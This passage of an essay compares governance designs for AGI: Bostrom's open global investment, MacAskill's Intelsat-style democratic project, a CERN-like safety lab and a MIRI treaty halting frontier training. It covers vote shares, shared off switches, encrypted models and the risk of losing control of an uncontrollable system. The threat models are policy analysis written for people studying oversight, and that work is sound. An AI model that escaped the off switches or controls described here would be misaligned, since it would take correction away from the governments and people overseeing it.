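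This division of work would end the race between Western companies to train larger models, while customers could still choose between suppliers. The project couldn't charge everyone monopoly prices or decide alone what people may use AI for. But it would have its newest models before anyone else. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a convincing way to stop such a project from ignoring its limits.

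A commenter on the note's online version gave a different reason for having few developers, based on Bostrom's urn. Every project that builds AGI draws another ball, and a single uncontrollable system could be enough for a catastrophe. If each of three projects had an independent 5 per cent chance of building one, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 14 per cent. Someone replied that one responsible lab could also save everyone, for example by finding a way to align AI and sharing it. Both can be true, but a shared solution helps only if it arrives before somebody builds the uncontrollable system and if the other labs use it.

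The commenter also argued that a regulator strict enough to decide who may train which model, when and how is itself a form of centralisation. The reply was that a regulator doesn't possess the models. This matters for the risk of dictatorship, since an official who can only refuse permission has no AI to seize power with. It matters less for loss of control, because a regulator that can stop every dangerous training run protects people about as well as an owner who can do the same.

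### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies and letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could block a product or stop development of more advanced models. But it would promise not to nationalise them, impose special taxes on them or force foreign shareholders to sell.

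The idea is that laws protecting property are older and better tested than any new institution for AGI. If powerful people at home and abroad owned shares, they would have a personal reason to resist a government takeover. Rival governments could share in the profits and vote at shareholders' meetings instead of turning to a race or sabotage. Investors would also pay for the work, so it would need little public money.

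Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer to the world than an American national project, which would give no ownership to the 95.8 per cent of people who live outside the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. The national project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, while he estimates that worldwide share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92.

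Share ownership doesn't show who has control, because shares can carry different numbers of votes. Bostrom suggests that some might carry one vote and others as many as 1,000. If founders held 1 per cent of the shares with 1,000 votes each, and all other shares had one vote, the founders would cast 91 per cent of the votes. He says the numbers are only illustrations and votes should ideally be widely spread, but founders have a reason to keep control.

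Foreign investors would also have to trust the host government, which would be harder after the June 2026 ban on foreign users of Anthropic's newest models. To make the promise more credible, Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad and giving foreign governments partial control over an off switch. Each government would regularly send a coded message, and the data centres would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries took part and the data centres needed four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to shut them down.

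Open global investment could involve one company or several. If there are several, they could still race each other unless the government restrains them. If there is only one, the government might have to suppress its competitors, and the company would have many of the advantages of a state monopoly. Bostrom also intends the model only for the period before superintelligence, and hopes that by then people will better understand what rules they need.

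### An international project modelled on Intelsat

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill proposes that a group of democracies build AGI together. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to do the work and ban other frontier training on their territory. MacAskill wants the project far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken. To get that lead, it would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, which he admits would bring AGI sooner.

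One model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have built the network alone, but wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962, and the United States and its allies signed interim agreements two years later. By 1969 the satellites covered every inhabited continent.

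The United States began with 60.1 per cent of Intelsat's votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. But important decisions needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so the Americans had to persuade at least some Europeans. On certain questions the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days, which prevented the Europeans from blocking a decision forever. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

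MacAskill's project would give the United States 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that follow the rules would get 10 per cent, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent to other countries and to companies. Most questions would need only an ordinary majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, including when to release a model and what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four of the nine founders could therefore block them.

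The full draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* leaves out the rule about founders and requires only a two-thirds vote for major decisions. Companies may buy shares but get no votes. If they bought all the shares on sale, and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 per cent, or 67.5 per cent of the votes. That would be enough to take every major decision alone, including changing the treaty. The allies therefore need the rule about founders if they are to be a check on the United States.

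The allies would have physical protections too. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could switch off the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt each model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could use it unless two-thirds of them agreed.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why the project would fix each country's votes in advance instead of basing them on population. The first project to build AGI might become so powerful that it was effectively a world government. If votes depended on population, a country could then gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. The note also argues for a coalition of democracies over a project run by all countries. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military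 would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

Members would have to renegotiate the arrangement within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Intelsat kept a similar promise, and its permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited the United States to 40 per cent of the votes. But in the 1960s American officials expected their technological lead to shrink anyway. An AGI project might widen the American lead, giving the United States less reason to give up votes and more power to refuse. MacAskill tentatively considers the project the best feasible option, but he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem to him more likely to solve alignment.

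### A laboratory for AI safety

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Each member country has one vote on CERN's council, and the founding agreement rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public. Some people who call for a "CERN for AI" want a similar laboratory to build AGI, while others want one that would only study how to make AI safe.

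Bostrom criticises the more ambitious version. A laboratory with AGI would have to prevent theft by staff from many countries, whereas physicists don't need to hide their discoveries. The laboratory might also work too slowly to keep up with companies. Even if it kept up, governments and companies could keep building their own AGI unless a separate agreement stopped them.

A safety laboratory avoids some of these problems. It would not have to win a race, and it could safely publish its methods for controlling AI. It would still need to experiment on the most capable models, but companies could let its researchers do this inside the companies' own secure data centres instead of handing over copies. Governments could spend as much on such a laboratory as they spent on Apollo, so they could accept that the stakes justify a very large programme without accepting that they justify a single controller.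 However, the laboratory couldn't make companies use its discoveries or wait for them, so somebody else would have to regulate the companies.

### Halting development by treaty

High stakes can also be a reason not to build the technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a treaty that could stop progress towards superintelligence for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and either could veto changes to the rules.

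The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Some models already public in 2025 exceeded that limit, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored building. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could make exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars.

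A limit on computing power would not be enough, because better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. The four researchers cite an estimate that this requirement falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would fit under the limit in about four years. Ho and colleagues later put the yearly gain at about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which would cut the time to about two and a half years. The treaty would therefore also ban some research into better methods. Its drafters dislike this but see no alternative, since people might otherwise be able to build dangerous systems on home computers, which nobody could monitor without intruding on private life. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

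The halt would end when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. The suggested tests include a record of solving alignment problems over many years, wide agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a single carefully monitored project to build it. Even this plan might therefore lead to something like the international project, but later and with more knowledge.

Critics may fear that such a treaty would help authoritarian governments, since officials would track chips and question researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave between one and ten people in charge of a superintelligence. That is a good answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less persuasive as an argument against the other designs, some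 of which would also prevent such a small group from having control.

Of the six designs, a halt protects most directly against loss of control, because people cannot lose control of a system that no one has built. It also requires the greatest sacrifice, since people would have to wait for whatever medicines and other benefits more advanced AI could bring. It is the only one of the six that would fail completely if a single capable developer evaded it.

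### Slow decisions

Supporters of a single project say that committees are too slow for a technology that might change within days. Several of the designers respond by making it easy to stop work and hard to resume it. Hastings-Woodhouse would copy the US government's network for its most urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Under the treaty halt, the head of the technical staff could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it.

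MacAskill would give the allies a say in only a few decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that sharing those decisions brings most of the benefits of an international project, and that leaving daily decisions to the United States avoids much of the bureaucracy. Bostrom accepts that regulation alone can't keep up with very rapid progress, so he would put officials inside the companies to watch events as they happen. He adds that the faster AI advances, the more the outcome will depend on the values and competence of a few people, which is a serious problem for any plan to share control.

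Stopping the project quickly protects people from an accident within it but doesn't slow a rival. If China were a month behind and still racing, a two-month halt would give it the lead. Slow decisions are therefore most dangerous for designs that don't restrain a close competitor, including the national project.

### Promises that can be broken

Most safeguards depend on the people they restrain. Congress could abolish Hastings-Woodhouse's board by passing another law, and the president might be able to do so without a law. She models the board's membership partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president appoints with the Senate's approval. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. Companies can change their own rules even more easily. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower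 its safeguards if a less cautious competitor overtook it.

The international designs are meant to give outsiders something they can withhold. Bostrom's foreign governments could stop sending their messages, and MacAskill's founders could refuse to unlock a model. The Netherlands could stop supplying the machines that every advanced chip factory needs. The 1946 plan would have spread the atomic plants among several countries for the same reason.

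These measures give a government more to lose by breaking its promise, but they can't rule that out. A government with half of the data centres on its territory could send engineers to disable the off switches, then train a new model on chips it already had. MacAskill suspects that the United States might refuse shared switches altogether. In that case, each founder could own some of the chips and destroy only its own. This would limit what a government could seize, but it would have to work before that government had a superintelligence to help it.

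### States that stay out

China could refuse to join any of these designs, as the Soviet Union refused to join the Baruch Plan. MacAskill would invite China as an ordinary member and offer every country that stopped frontier training a share of the profits, cheap access to AI and a promise to respect its sovereignty. Countries that continued training would lose all AI-related trade. But China could never outvote the United States, which might have superintelligence before anyone could test whether it would keep its promises. China could therefore object for much the same reasons as the Soviet Union did in 1946. Forethought itself lists a possible race or conflict with China as a disadvantage compared with a UN-run project.

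Bostrom concedes that the right to buy shares is not enough today to make America's rivals give up their own projects, though it might make those projects less urgent. The proposal for a halt acknowledges that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to agree to one. It suggests starting with easier steps, such as sharing information, in the hope that both governments will change their minds as they learn more about the danger. If the two did agree, they could probably bring in most other countries with offers of security and computing power, or with sanctions. An American pause without China would gain only about six months, by the proposal's estimate.

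A country's refusal to take part weakens some alternatives to a single state project more than others. A halt needs nearly every capable country to take part, so one refusal could make it useless. An international project without China would still face a Chinese competitor, but so would an American national project. Giving eight allies a veto over major decisions would also make it harder for an American president to misuse the technology. To defend premise 4 against this design, an advocate of a national project would have to show that the allies would cause enough delay or leak enough secrets to outweigh that protection.
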